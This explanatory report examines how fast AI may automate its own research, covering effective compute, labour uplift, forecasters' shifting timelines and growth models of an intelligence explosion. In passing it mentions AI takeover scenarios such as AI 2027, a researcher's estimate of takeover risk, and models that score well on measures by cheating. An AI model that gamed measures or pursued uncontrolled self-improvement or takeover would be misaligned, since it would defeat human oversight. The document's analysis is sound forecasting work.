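# Fast or slow progress in automated AI research, and how governments can plan for both

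## What automated AI research is, and what fast and slow progress mean

Automated AI research is the use of artificial intelligence (AI) to do the work of improving AI. Staff at companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI now hand a growing share of the work of building large AI models to the models they already have. If each generation of models makes the next one quicker to build, progress could keep accelerating. Experts disagree about whether this will happen and how large the effect would be, and the answer affects how much time governments have to prepare.

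In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) define AI research and development (AI R&D) as the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable. This includes collecting data, inventing algorithms and training procedures, designing better chips and making tools for models to use. It excludes the use of AI in other sciences, such as drug discovery. They define automation of AI R&D as any use of AI that speeds it up. This definition is deliberately broad and covers both a programmer's coding assistant and a research process that AI runs from end to end.

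### What AI researchers do

A modern AI model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Training is the long automatic process that sets those numbers. Researchers improve models by experiment, because they can't write a better one directly as they could a spreadsheet program. They change something about the training, see whether a small test model comes out better, and use whatever works in the next large training run.

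Toner and colleagues divide this work between the two main jobs at the leading companies. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas should get computing power. Research engineers write the code for experiments, monitor them for crashes, find and fix faults, and build datasets. The jobs overlap a good deal in practice.

Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would reason better if its training data included more worked mathematical proofs. Coming up with that idea is scientific work, and so is deciding how big a test it merits and what to compare it with. The engineering work is collecting the proofs, writing the code that mixes them into the data, starting the run on a few hundred chips, and noticing when a chip fails overnight. If the model then scores two points higher, working out whether the proofs or luck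 raised the score is scientific work again.

AI has so far helped more with engineering than with science, much as people in the field expected. Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for *Automation of AI R&D*, and all eight thought that automation over the next five years would affect mainly coding and debugging, and hardly at all forming hypotheses or analysing results. The interviews also showed that high-level planning takes relatively few hours, but a project's productivity depends on it. A company could therefore automate most of its researchers' daily work and still depend on people for the most important part, planning.

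### The inputs to progress, and effective compute

The four inputs to AI progress are labour, compute, algorithms and data. Labour means the work of scientists and engineers, and compute is the computing power that companies use to train models, run them and experiment on them. Algorithms are the methods for building and training a model. Data includes text and the practice problems on which models learn by trial and error.

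Automation adds labour first, and some of that labour then produces other inputs. For example, an employee of a leading AI company told the workshop behind Toner and colleagues' report that they had used internal AI tools to generate around a thousand new practice environments for future models, far more than one person could have made. Compute is harder to increase this way because it requires more chips, buildings and electricity.

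Researchers often combine compute and algorithms into one number, effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Suppose a company trains this year's model with four times the compute of last year's. (Anthropic's total spending on compute has been growing about that fast, according to *Our latest work* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends.) Suppose its researchers have also improved the training method, so that reaching a given level of performance takes a third of the compute it used to. Effective compute is then 4 × 3 = 12 times last year's.

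Now let AI help the researchers fit two years of algorithmic progress into one. The gain from algorithms becomes 3 × 3 = 9, the supply of chips stays as it was, and effective compute grows by 4 × 9 = 36 times. That sounds like three times as much progress, but growth of this kind compounds, so the fair comparison is with how long the old pace would have needed to reach 36. The answer is about 1.44 years, because 12 to the power of 1.44 is roughly 36. Algorithms improved twice as fast, and the whole effort moved 44% faster. (The sum treats compute and algorithms as independent, which is a simplification: finding better algorithms takes experiments, and experiments take compute.)

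Labour uplift and overall acceleration are often confused. Labour uplift is how many times faster researchers work with AI than without it. Overall acceleration is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than they did in an earlier period. Suppose researchers had to work four times faster to double the pace of algorithmic progress, because they would still have to wait for their experiments to finish. A labour uplift of 4 would then have produced an overall acceleration of 1.44. These numbers are invented, but overall acceleration is always smaller than the labour uplift behind it, because the other inputs don't speed up as much.

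Real figures show a gap in the same direction. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, in which the median respondent guessed that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI. The company suspects the true figure was somewhat lower. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises an estimate from later that year by METR, an outside testing organisation, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at roughly twice their previous pace. The two figures have different baselines, so dividing one by the other isn't meaningful, but reports of fourfold productivity and twofold progress can both be right.

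### Degrees of automation

Anthropic's account of its own history illustrates the steps toward automated AI research. Until 2023 its staff wrote their code and documents themselves. Then they began asking chatbots for short pieces of code and pasting in the results. From 2025 they used coding agents, AI systems that carry out many steps on their own with tools such as a text editor, to write and edit whole files. The agents of 2026 also run the code and delegate hours of work to other agents. In the step still to come, which Anthropic calls "closing the loop", agents would build and train the next model themselves.

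Most work in 2026 falls in the middle of this range. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, and found that in a typical session people made most of the decisions about what to do and the agent made most of those about how to do it. OpenAI describes something similar among its own researchers. In September 2026 the company announced that it had an automated "research intern", which OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully had needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning was a minimal share of the agents'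 output. People still set the priorities, judge the results and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

An AI may be excellent at finding bugs and poor at choosing projects, so a single figure for how automated a laboratory is would hide these differences. Epoch AI instead lists over sixty tasks that make up AI R&D and rates each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. Toner and colleagues use four broader levels, from lowest to highest: software and hardware engineering, conducting experiments, proposing experiments, and strategy and leadership. As of January 2026, they knew of no standard tests for the top two levels. They warn that evidence of AI reaching those levels may not appear until shortly before full automation.

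The most extreme form of automated AI research is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build more capable successors, which then do the same. If the improvements compounded, they would cause an intelligence explosion, a very rapid growth in AI capabilities. Full automation doesn't guarantee an explosion, because progress could still slow if each advance were harder to make than the last.

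### Four meanings of "fast"

People who expect fast progress may mean different things by "fast". Some mean an early date for a milestone, such as a superhuman AI researcher. A company would rather rely on such an AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Others mean a high rate of improvement, with models getting much better every year. Some mean a rising rate, with each year bringing more improvement than the year before. Others mean quick effects on jobs, science, security and daily life. "Slow" has four corresponding senses, and a person can consistently expect fast progress in one sense and slow progress in another.

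A common measure of an AI's ability is its time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues proposed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The time horizon is the length of task that the AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person takes. An AI with a one-hour time horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take an expert an hour, though the AI itself may need five minutes or all night.

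Two hypothetical paths for AI capabilities both start from a time horizon of one working day. On the steady path, the time horizon doubles every four months indefinitely. On the accelerating path, the first doubling takes eight months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

The steady path reaches tasks of sixteen working days after 16 months, while the accelerating path takes more than 27. Anyone waiting for that milestone would call the steady path the fast one, though its rate never rises. The accelerating path only starts doubling faster than every four months in its fourth year, and it catches up after about five and a half years. Its doubling times then become so short that infinitely many doublings would fit before month 80. No real process could follow the rule that far, since it would run out of chips or good ideas first, but this is the mathematical pattern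 behind talk of an "explosion". METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models with a milder version, in which automation compresses many years of progress at the current rate into months.

The rate of progress has been rising. According to Anthropic, time horizons now double about every four months, compared with every seven months previously. A few years of data are not enough to tell whether the rise will last.

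AI's effects on society can lag behind progress in AI research. Epoch AI points to GDPval, an OpenAI test of professional work. Models caught up with human experts on it soon after its release, but the effect on the economy remained muted. Anthropic argues that even with full recursive self-improvement, more intelligence in the laboratory couldn't reveal what a drug does over decades of use or bring an election forward. Toner and colleagues say a lag between automated laboratories and effects in the outside world could give policymakers time to respond, though participants in their workshop disagreed about whether to expect one.

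Society can also change quickly while capabilities stand still. In the first weeks of a project to secure important software, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities, so many that patching them became the bottleneck. The people patching them would have had just as much work even if no better model had followed.

### From Good's conjecture to a company goal

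The mathematician I. J. Good presented the idea of self-improving machines in talks in 1962 and 1963 and finished a written version in May 1964, according to a note of his reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) describes a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones. There would "then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", Good wrote, and human intelligence "would be left far behind". He thought humanity's survival depended on building the machine early, and guessed that it would contain vast artificial neural circuitry.

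Good's argument is short and relies heavily on the word "unquestionably". It shows that an ultraintelligent machine could improve on its own design, but leaves open how large each improvement would be, how long it would take, and what else it would require. Most of the later debate is about those questions. Good also started from a machine already better than people at everything, whereas the automation now under way began with machines that did a few things well.

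The idea was a subject of speculation for decades, but by 2025 it had become a company goal with target dates. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company could plausibly have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). OpenAI still holds to the 2028 goal but admits that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. Anthropic writes that its own trends point towards recursive self-improvement, but that the outcome is not inevitable. Toner and colleagues report that other observers take a more mundane view, comparing AI tools in research to the move from machine code to modern programming languages, which made programmers far more productive and left them in charge.

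### What the leading models can do in late 2026

The two models at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index in November 2026 were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Models like these can write and test software, run experiments and monitor training runs, often for hours without help. They do best when someone has set the goal and a way to check the result. Their performance is uneven, even within AI research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own but fail 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of finished models. Epoch AI tested six models, including the two leaders, on real tasks from its own office, and none met its standard for an employee. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026)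 concludes from METR's tests of public models that the abilities that matter for AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure.

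## What forecasters expect and how their dates have moved

Published dates for the automation of AI research, and for the broader abilities that might follow it, range from early 2027 to well past 2050. Some forecasters have moved their dates by years within a few months. A date means little unless the reader knows which event it refers to, when the forecaster gave it and what the forecaster assumed.

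### The AI Futures Project's revisions

The AI Futures Project is a small research group that revises its forecasts every few months and explains the changes. It became known for *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues in which a company fully automates its coding and goes on to build superintelligence, all during 2027. Eli Lifland, a member of the group, said on the AXRP podcast (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that they wrote it because plenty of people talked about an AI takeover but weren't working out what one would look like.

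The title is easy to misread, and the group later added a note about it. When the scenario came out, its authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year. Their medians, the dates by which they gave even odds, were somewhat later because the rest of their probability was spread over many later years.

The group forecasts a sequence of milestones. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The superhuman AI researcher comes next, and also has the judgement of the best human scientists. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, is at least as good as top human experts at virtually every cognitive task, and a superintelligence is much better than those experts.

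In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its forecasting model, and its median date for full coding automation moved three to five years later. *AI Futures Model* (2025) attributes most of the change to better modelling and the rest to new evidence. The old model assumed that if AI permanently doubled the speed of research, software would improve twice as fast forever, even though ideas get harder to find. It also overstated, partly because of a bug, how much AI would help before it could do all the coding. Fixing both faults added about two years. Expecting slower growth in compute and staff added roughly another year, as did accounting for the compute that experiments use. The remaining year came mostly from revised guesses about time horizons.

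Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, then moved their dates earlier twice. These are their medians for the Automated Coder:

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the April change to unexpectedly fast progress in coding agents. Kokotajlo and Lifland had both thought that time horizons were doubling every five and a half months, but Kokotajlo now estimated four months and Lifland four and a half. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made explicit that their dates assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government holding it back. Kokotajlo's 80% range for the Automated Coder ran from January 2027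 to April 2030, and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070.

The largest move came in November 2026, after METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that they all now thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Less than three months earlier, Lifland had given even odds that an Automated Coder, which is easier to build, would arrive by January 2030. The update also put the chance of a TED-AI before 2028 at 35 to 65%.

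The group reads METR's figures as showing that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times faster. In August, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. The measurement could easily be off, since METR would not have been surprised by a true total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3. But the group mainly suspects its model, though it couldn't settle which part had failed. One possibility is the model's estimate of the speed-up from partly automated research. The new model's lower estimate was largely why the dates moved later in December 2025, and METR found that speed-up to be larger than expected. The speed-up is now about five months ahead of the original *AI 2027* scenario.

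### How the group gets its dates

The group's oldest method extends the trend in time horizons. The group guesses how long a task an AI must be able to complete to count as an Automated Coder, then calculates when the trend will reach that length. Both steps are uncertain. In April Kokotajlo cut the required time horizon from three years of human work to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The shape of the trend matters even more. Kokotajlo prefers an accelerating curve to a steady one, since an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. In December 2025, switching to steady doublings delayed his date for the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. Steady doublings at the faster recent pace of one every four months gave 2030.

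By August the group preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the labour uplift of software engineers alone. An uplift of 1 means that AI adds nothing, so the method assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo put present uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026, giving a date of May 2028. The group also derived a doubling time of three and a half months from Anthropic's staff surveys, after correcting for one unusually strong model. With that doubling time, the date is November 2027.

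The starting value is also hard to estimate. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* cites a METR study with estimates of only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. It also cites a survey of Anthropic staff that averaged 4.

A third method uses revenue. The leading AI company's annualised revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points its models gained on Epoch AI's capabilities index. The group extends that relationship and guesses how much an AI company would be earning when it first had an Automated Coder. A cruder version in the December 2025 post extended the AI companies' revenue, which was then about $20 billion and growing 4.1-fold a year. It would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on prices and on how much compute a company sets aside for customers.

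Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same date for the Automated Coder. Their agreement is some evidence for that date, but weaker than three independent measurements would be, because he chose the inputs to each. The group admits that it may have unconsciously preferred inputs that confirmed its existing views.

Getting from an Automated Coder to a superhuman AI researcher depends on research judgement, which the group calls "research taste". This is the skill of choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. Because compute limits the number of experiments, choosing good ones matters more as coding speeds up. Evidence on this skill is limited. Brendan Halstead, the third August forecaster, cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts' research judgement on tasks with checkable answers.

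In November a straight line through the group's estimates of research judgement reached the level of a superhuman AI researcher in July or September 2027, depending on how it handled uncertainty. Labour uplift gave mid-2028, and Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI carries out gave late 2027. The earliest date, February 2027, was the median among simulated futures from Lifland and colleagues' full model in which AI was speeding progress up 1.7 times by November 2026. The median became later when they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May. I'd trust the February date least, since it comes from the few runs that matched a result that was very unlikely under the model.

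### How the scenario has held up

*AI 2027* contained many predictions specific enough to check. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the quantities they had forecast were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July, and the August update gave 70 to 90%, depending on which measures are used and how they are averaged. At 65%, the scenario's progression from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029 instead of within 2027.

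The average hides large differences. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion forecast. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, the scenario predicted 85% by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. AI's speed-up of research was well behind schedule, mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of where the speed-up stood at the start. The blog Second Thoughts objected that this speed-up, which is central to the scenario, was at only 17% of its predicted level, while benchmark scores and data centre construction raised the average. The objection was fair at the time, but METR's November estimate has since put the speed-up ahead of the scenario, which suggests that the grade depends heavily on numbers nobody can yet measure well.

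### What larger panels expect

The Forecasting Research Institute polls hundreds of people on AI, including computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers. It also polls superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and members of the US public. Its polls give far later dates. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a poll from 20 April to 11 May 2026, in which the median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

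The institute counts a system as AGI only if it is commercially available and outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. On that assumption, experts put a 25% chance on AGI arriving by 2039 and a 75% chance on it arriving by 2065. Multiplying by the 80% gives rough overall chances of 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. The overall chance would reach 50% only in the late 2050s.

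Another of the institute's surveys asked about the pace of progress up to 2030. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, described three possible states of the technology:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant and can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and automated laboratories make rapid advances in fields such as solar cells.
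- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, compresses years of research into months or days, and runs robots that can help in any home or factory.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists gave the slow scenario 39%, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. The scenarios counted an ability only if AI matched people on cost and reliability. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) lists similar odds of slow progress from other groups: 38% for AI experts, 45% for superforecasters and 41% for the public. Individuals differed much more. The superforecaster who writes the blog Bayesian Investor gave slow progress 3% and rapid progress 49%.

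In a similar question from 2025, the institute asked experts what share of the panel would pick each scenario as the best match when 2030 came. The answers were 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress. The institute first reported these figures as the chances of each scenario, then corrected the wording in *Introducing LEAP* after readers pointed out the mistake. Because the figures are predicted shares of the panel, they don't measure how likely the experts thought each scenario was.

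### How accurate the panels have been

The panels have repeatedly underestimated progress on technical milestones. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). AI reached that standard in July 2025. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), experts gave a 10% chance to AI solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize problem, a famous open question in mathematics, by 2027. OpenAI's agents solved one in September 2026.

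Coding results have also arrived sooner than forecasters expected. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert in late 2025 expected the best score on a hard programming test to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, though one reader pointed out that this meant solving five of fifteen problems. In spring 2026, the panel expected the longest time horizon at 80% success to reach three to four hours by the end of the year. Before that poll closed, Claude Mythos Preview had already reached three hours and six minutes.

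These misses are a reason to move the panel's dates earlier, but it's unclear by how much, because doing well on a test is a long way from outperforming professionals in every office job. Forecasters have also overestimated progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey whose respondents expected a top score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, but the best score was 81%. The same respondents underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by about half.

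### Company leaders and independent forecasters

Leaders of AI companies gave early dates well before the evidence of 2026. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected systems matching Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* argues that this was unlikely. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in August 2025 that AI with all human cognitive abilities might be five to ten years away, possibly nearer five. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, has since 2001 given a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028. Some early dates have already passed without the predicted AI arriving. In December 2024 Elon Musk thought it increasingly likely that AI would exceed any single person's intelligence by the end of 2025, but a year after that date the leading models still fell short of Epoch AI's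 standard for an ordinary employee.

The US public expects slower technical progress than the companies or the experts do. In spring 2026, the median member of the public expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success in 2037, while the median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster said 2028.

Independent forecasters have tended to move together. FutureSearch (2026) tracks people who publish and update dates for AI that does most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than humans. Only one of them moved to an earlier date during 2025, but *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) shows that everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier one. Forecasters agree partly because they follow the same news and talk to each other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of separate judgements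 would be.

Reactions to METR's November estimate varied more. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50% and warned that some people were overreacting. He also reported that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030, and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano saw a risk of AI takeover within six to twelve months.

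### Why the dates are so far apart

The 2027 and 2050 forecasts differ partly because they refer to different milestones. A superhuman AI researcher could exist inside one company while lawyers and accountants still outperformed AI at much of their work. Wording alone can move a date by decades. The median forecast in a 2023 survey of AI academics was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task, but 2116 for all occupations becoming fully automatable.

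Different definitions can't explain the whole gap, however. A TED-AI must match top experts, a higher standard than the institute's 90th-percentile professional, yet the AI Futures Project gives it a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. The institute does add requirements about cost and commercial release, and most of its panel must agree that AGI exists. A panellist who expects AGI in 2035 but thinks colleagues will be slow to recognise it should give a later date. Those requirements might add several years to the forecast, but they are very unlikely to add twenty.

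The difference in polling dates explains a few more years of the gap. In April 2026, when the institute was starting its poll, Lifland's median for the Automated Coder was mid-2030. In February, Lifland had expected superintelligence about two years after the Automated Coder. Together, these forecasts imply a TED-AI by around 2032, still about 18 years before the panel's date. The panel might well give earlier dates if the institute asked again now.

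The choice of respondents matters because people who join a group devoted to forecasting an intelligence explosion probably found the idea plausible before joining. Profession seems to matter much less, since the institute found hardly any systematic differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers. Karger and colleagues also found more disagreement within groups than between them.

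*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributes about half of the spread in its forecasts to differences between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. That uncertainty can be wide even for someone known for early dates, such as Lifland, whose August range for the Automated Coder stretched to 2070. Experts disagree largely about whether faster AI research will keep accelerating itself or run short of compute and good ideas first.

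## The case for rapid progress

People who expect AI research to keep accelerating itself make four claims. First, AI will become able to do the work of AI researchers. Second, companies will run enough copies of it to increase their research workforce many times over. Third, that workforce will build better AI, which will do better research. Fourth, these gains will compound faster than new ideas become harder to find. If only the first three claims were true, progress would jump when AI took over the research and then slow down again.

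### Taking over the research

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies may well automate AI research before most other work. The work is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success, and automating it would give a company a large advantage over its rivals. AI already does parts of it well. One automated system came up with research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference, though workshops can have lower standards than the main conference.

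Patel (2026) makes a bolder argument in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, based on AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 the leading models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. Three years later, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. The problem is whether the equations for flowing liquids and gases can break down, and the agents found a case in which the fluid's speed becomes infinite. Mathematics suits AI because a computer can check whether a proof is correct, so a model can make many attempts and learn from the ones that work.

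The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful mathematical questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that this matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, and a new concept can be worth more to them than the answer to an old question. An AI company mainly wants to know whether a change makes training cheaper or the model smarter, and it can use the change without knowing why it works. Patel also thinks that persistence and a wide knowledge of existing ideas can achieve a lot in AI research. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas argues that people could have invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, two years before it appeared in 2017.

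But AI research is harder to check than mathematics. A correct proof stays correct, and checking it takes little effort. The nearest equivalent in AI research is held-out loss, an objective measure of how badly a model predicts text that it didn't see in training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines figures for 13 models that OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5, and finds that loss has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Larger training runs also reduce loss, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the improvement came from automated research.

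Held-out loss also misses some kinds of progress. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error after its initial training.

Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, argued that most of the work of building general AI lies in defining a good measure, one on which a model can't score well by cheating. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, suggested several measures, such as how fast an AI masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether an AI trained only on texts written before 1700 can work out general relativity. Patel added that real advances tend to show up on many measures at once. For example, the transformer's inventors designed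 it for translation, but it also turned out to be good at writing text and generating images.

Such tests are harder to cheat on, but they can be slow and expensive. A company has to train a new model for each relativity test, so it could run the test only occasionally. Cheaper tests on small models can be misleading, because some changes help large models much more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a design that makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run and 4 times as efficient in a large one. Someone who tried it only on a small model would probably discard it.

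Wu also stressed that much of the progress depends on good data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) found support for this by training small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better models made it only 3.7 times as efficient. But Patel says the data improved mainly because machine-learning researchers found better ways to filter it and to generate more of it artificially, which didn't require expertise in any other subject. If so, AI that can do machine-learning research could improve data as well. The models were tested mostly on easy multiple-choice questions, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same is true of data for harder skills.

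Another objection is that AI that is good at checkable work may remain poor at everything else. Patel admits that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't replace his video editor. He replies that an AI that was good only at AI research could still build successors that were better at most things, just as GPT-6 is far better than GPT-3 at almost everything. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, agrees that models will soon be superhuman at the engineering behind large training runs, but doubts that this will make them dramatically different in nature. Patel's argument is convincing for engineering and for improving known methods, where quick experiments give clear results, but weaker for choosing what to measure and for ideas whose benefits appear only at large scale.

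### Copies and the productivity multiplier

Training a model takes far more compute than running a copy of it, so a company that has trained a model to do AI research can use the same chips to run a very large number of copies. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day. In one set of AI research tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on tasks lasting up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. At that rate, 10 trillion tokens a day is equivalent to the work of 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error in either direction gives a range of 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands that the leading companies now employ.

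The estimate assumes that an expert-level AI would need no more computing power to run than today's models. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, warn that the first such AI might need thousands of seconds of computing to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people. They expect this inefficiency to shrink quickly, since they estimate that AI's efficiency doubles about every six months, a rate that gives a tenfold gain in about 20 months.

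Having many automated researchers may not make up for their limited ability. The usual growth models imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible. If Tadepalli is right, millions of mediocre automated researchers would achieve less than these models predict, but making each of them more able would achieve more than predicted.

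AI could speed up research a great deal even before it can do every task. People often describe this speed-up as a productivity multiplier, or labour uplift. Eth and Davidson note that if AI did 95% of the tasks, people could concentrate on the remaining 5% and give them 20 times as much effort. Similarly, the multiplier is 2 when AI does half the tasks, 10 when it does 90% and 100 when it does 99%. In the explosive scenario, a higher multiplier brings the next model sooner, and that model takes over more of the remaining tasks, so the multiplier rises more and more steeply. The calculation assumes that AI does its share almost instantly and that everyone is equally useful on the remaining tasks. It is also an example of Amdahl's law, which sceptics use to show how a few hard-to-automate tasks could limit the overall speed-up.

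### The feedback loop

Eth and Davidson, writing for the research organisation Forethought, illustrate the feedback loop with an imaginary laboratory with a fixed stock of chips. At first the chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough new ideas to double the AI's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. The next doubling takes three papers, which two researchers can write in a month and a half. If the number of papers needed keeps rising by half with each doubling, each doubling takes 75% as long as the one before, and infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months.

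If the number of papers needed for each doubling instead triples each time, from two to six to eighteen, the doublings take two months, then three, then four and a half, and progress keeps slowing. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates only if the work needed grows by less than a factor of two from one doubling to the next, because the workforce doubles each time.

Economists use an equation for the same contest. If A is the level of AI software and R is the amount of research effort, then:

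Rate at which A increases = A^(1−b) × R^l

The number b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With b = 0.5, once software is four times better, the same effort improves it half as fast in percentage terms. The number l measures the returns to effort. With l = 0.6, doubling the effort speeds up progress by only about 52%, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work.

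Today R depends largely on how many researchers companies can hire. After full automation it depends on the AI itself, since software that is twice as good can do twice as much research on the same chips. R therefore grows in proportion to A, and the percentage growth rate of A becomes proportional to A^(l−b). This rate rises over time if l is larger than b, that is, if r = l/b exceeds 1. Each doubling of A takes 2^(b−l) times as long as the one before.

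With b = 0.5 and l = 0.6, r is 1.2 and each doubling takes about 7% less time than the one before. With l = 0.4, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 7% more. If the first doubling took six months, ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold improvement, would take 60 months at a constant pace, about 45 months with r = 1.2 and about 84 months with r = 0.8. An r slightly above 1 is enough for an explosion in the mathematical sense, but for the first year or two the acceleration would be hard to distinguish from steady growth.

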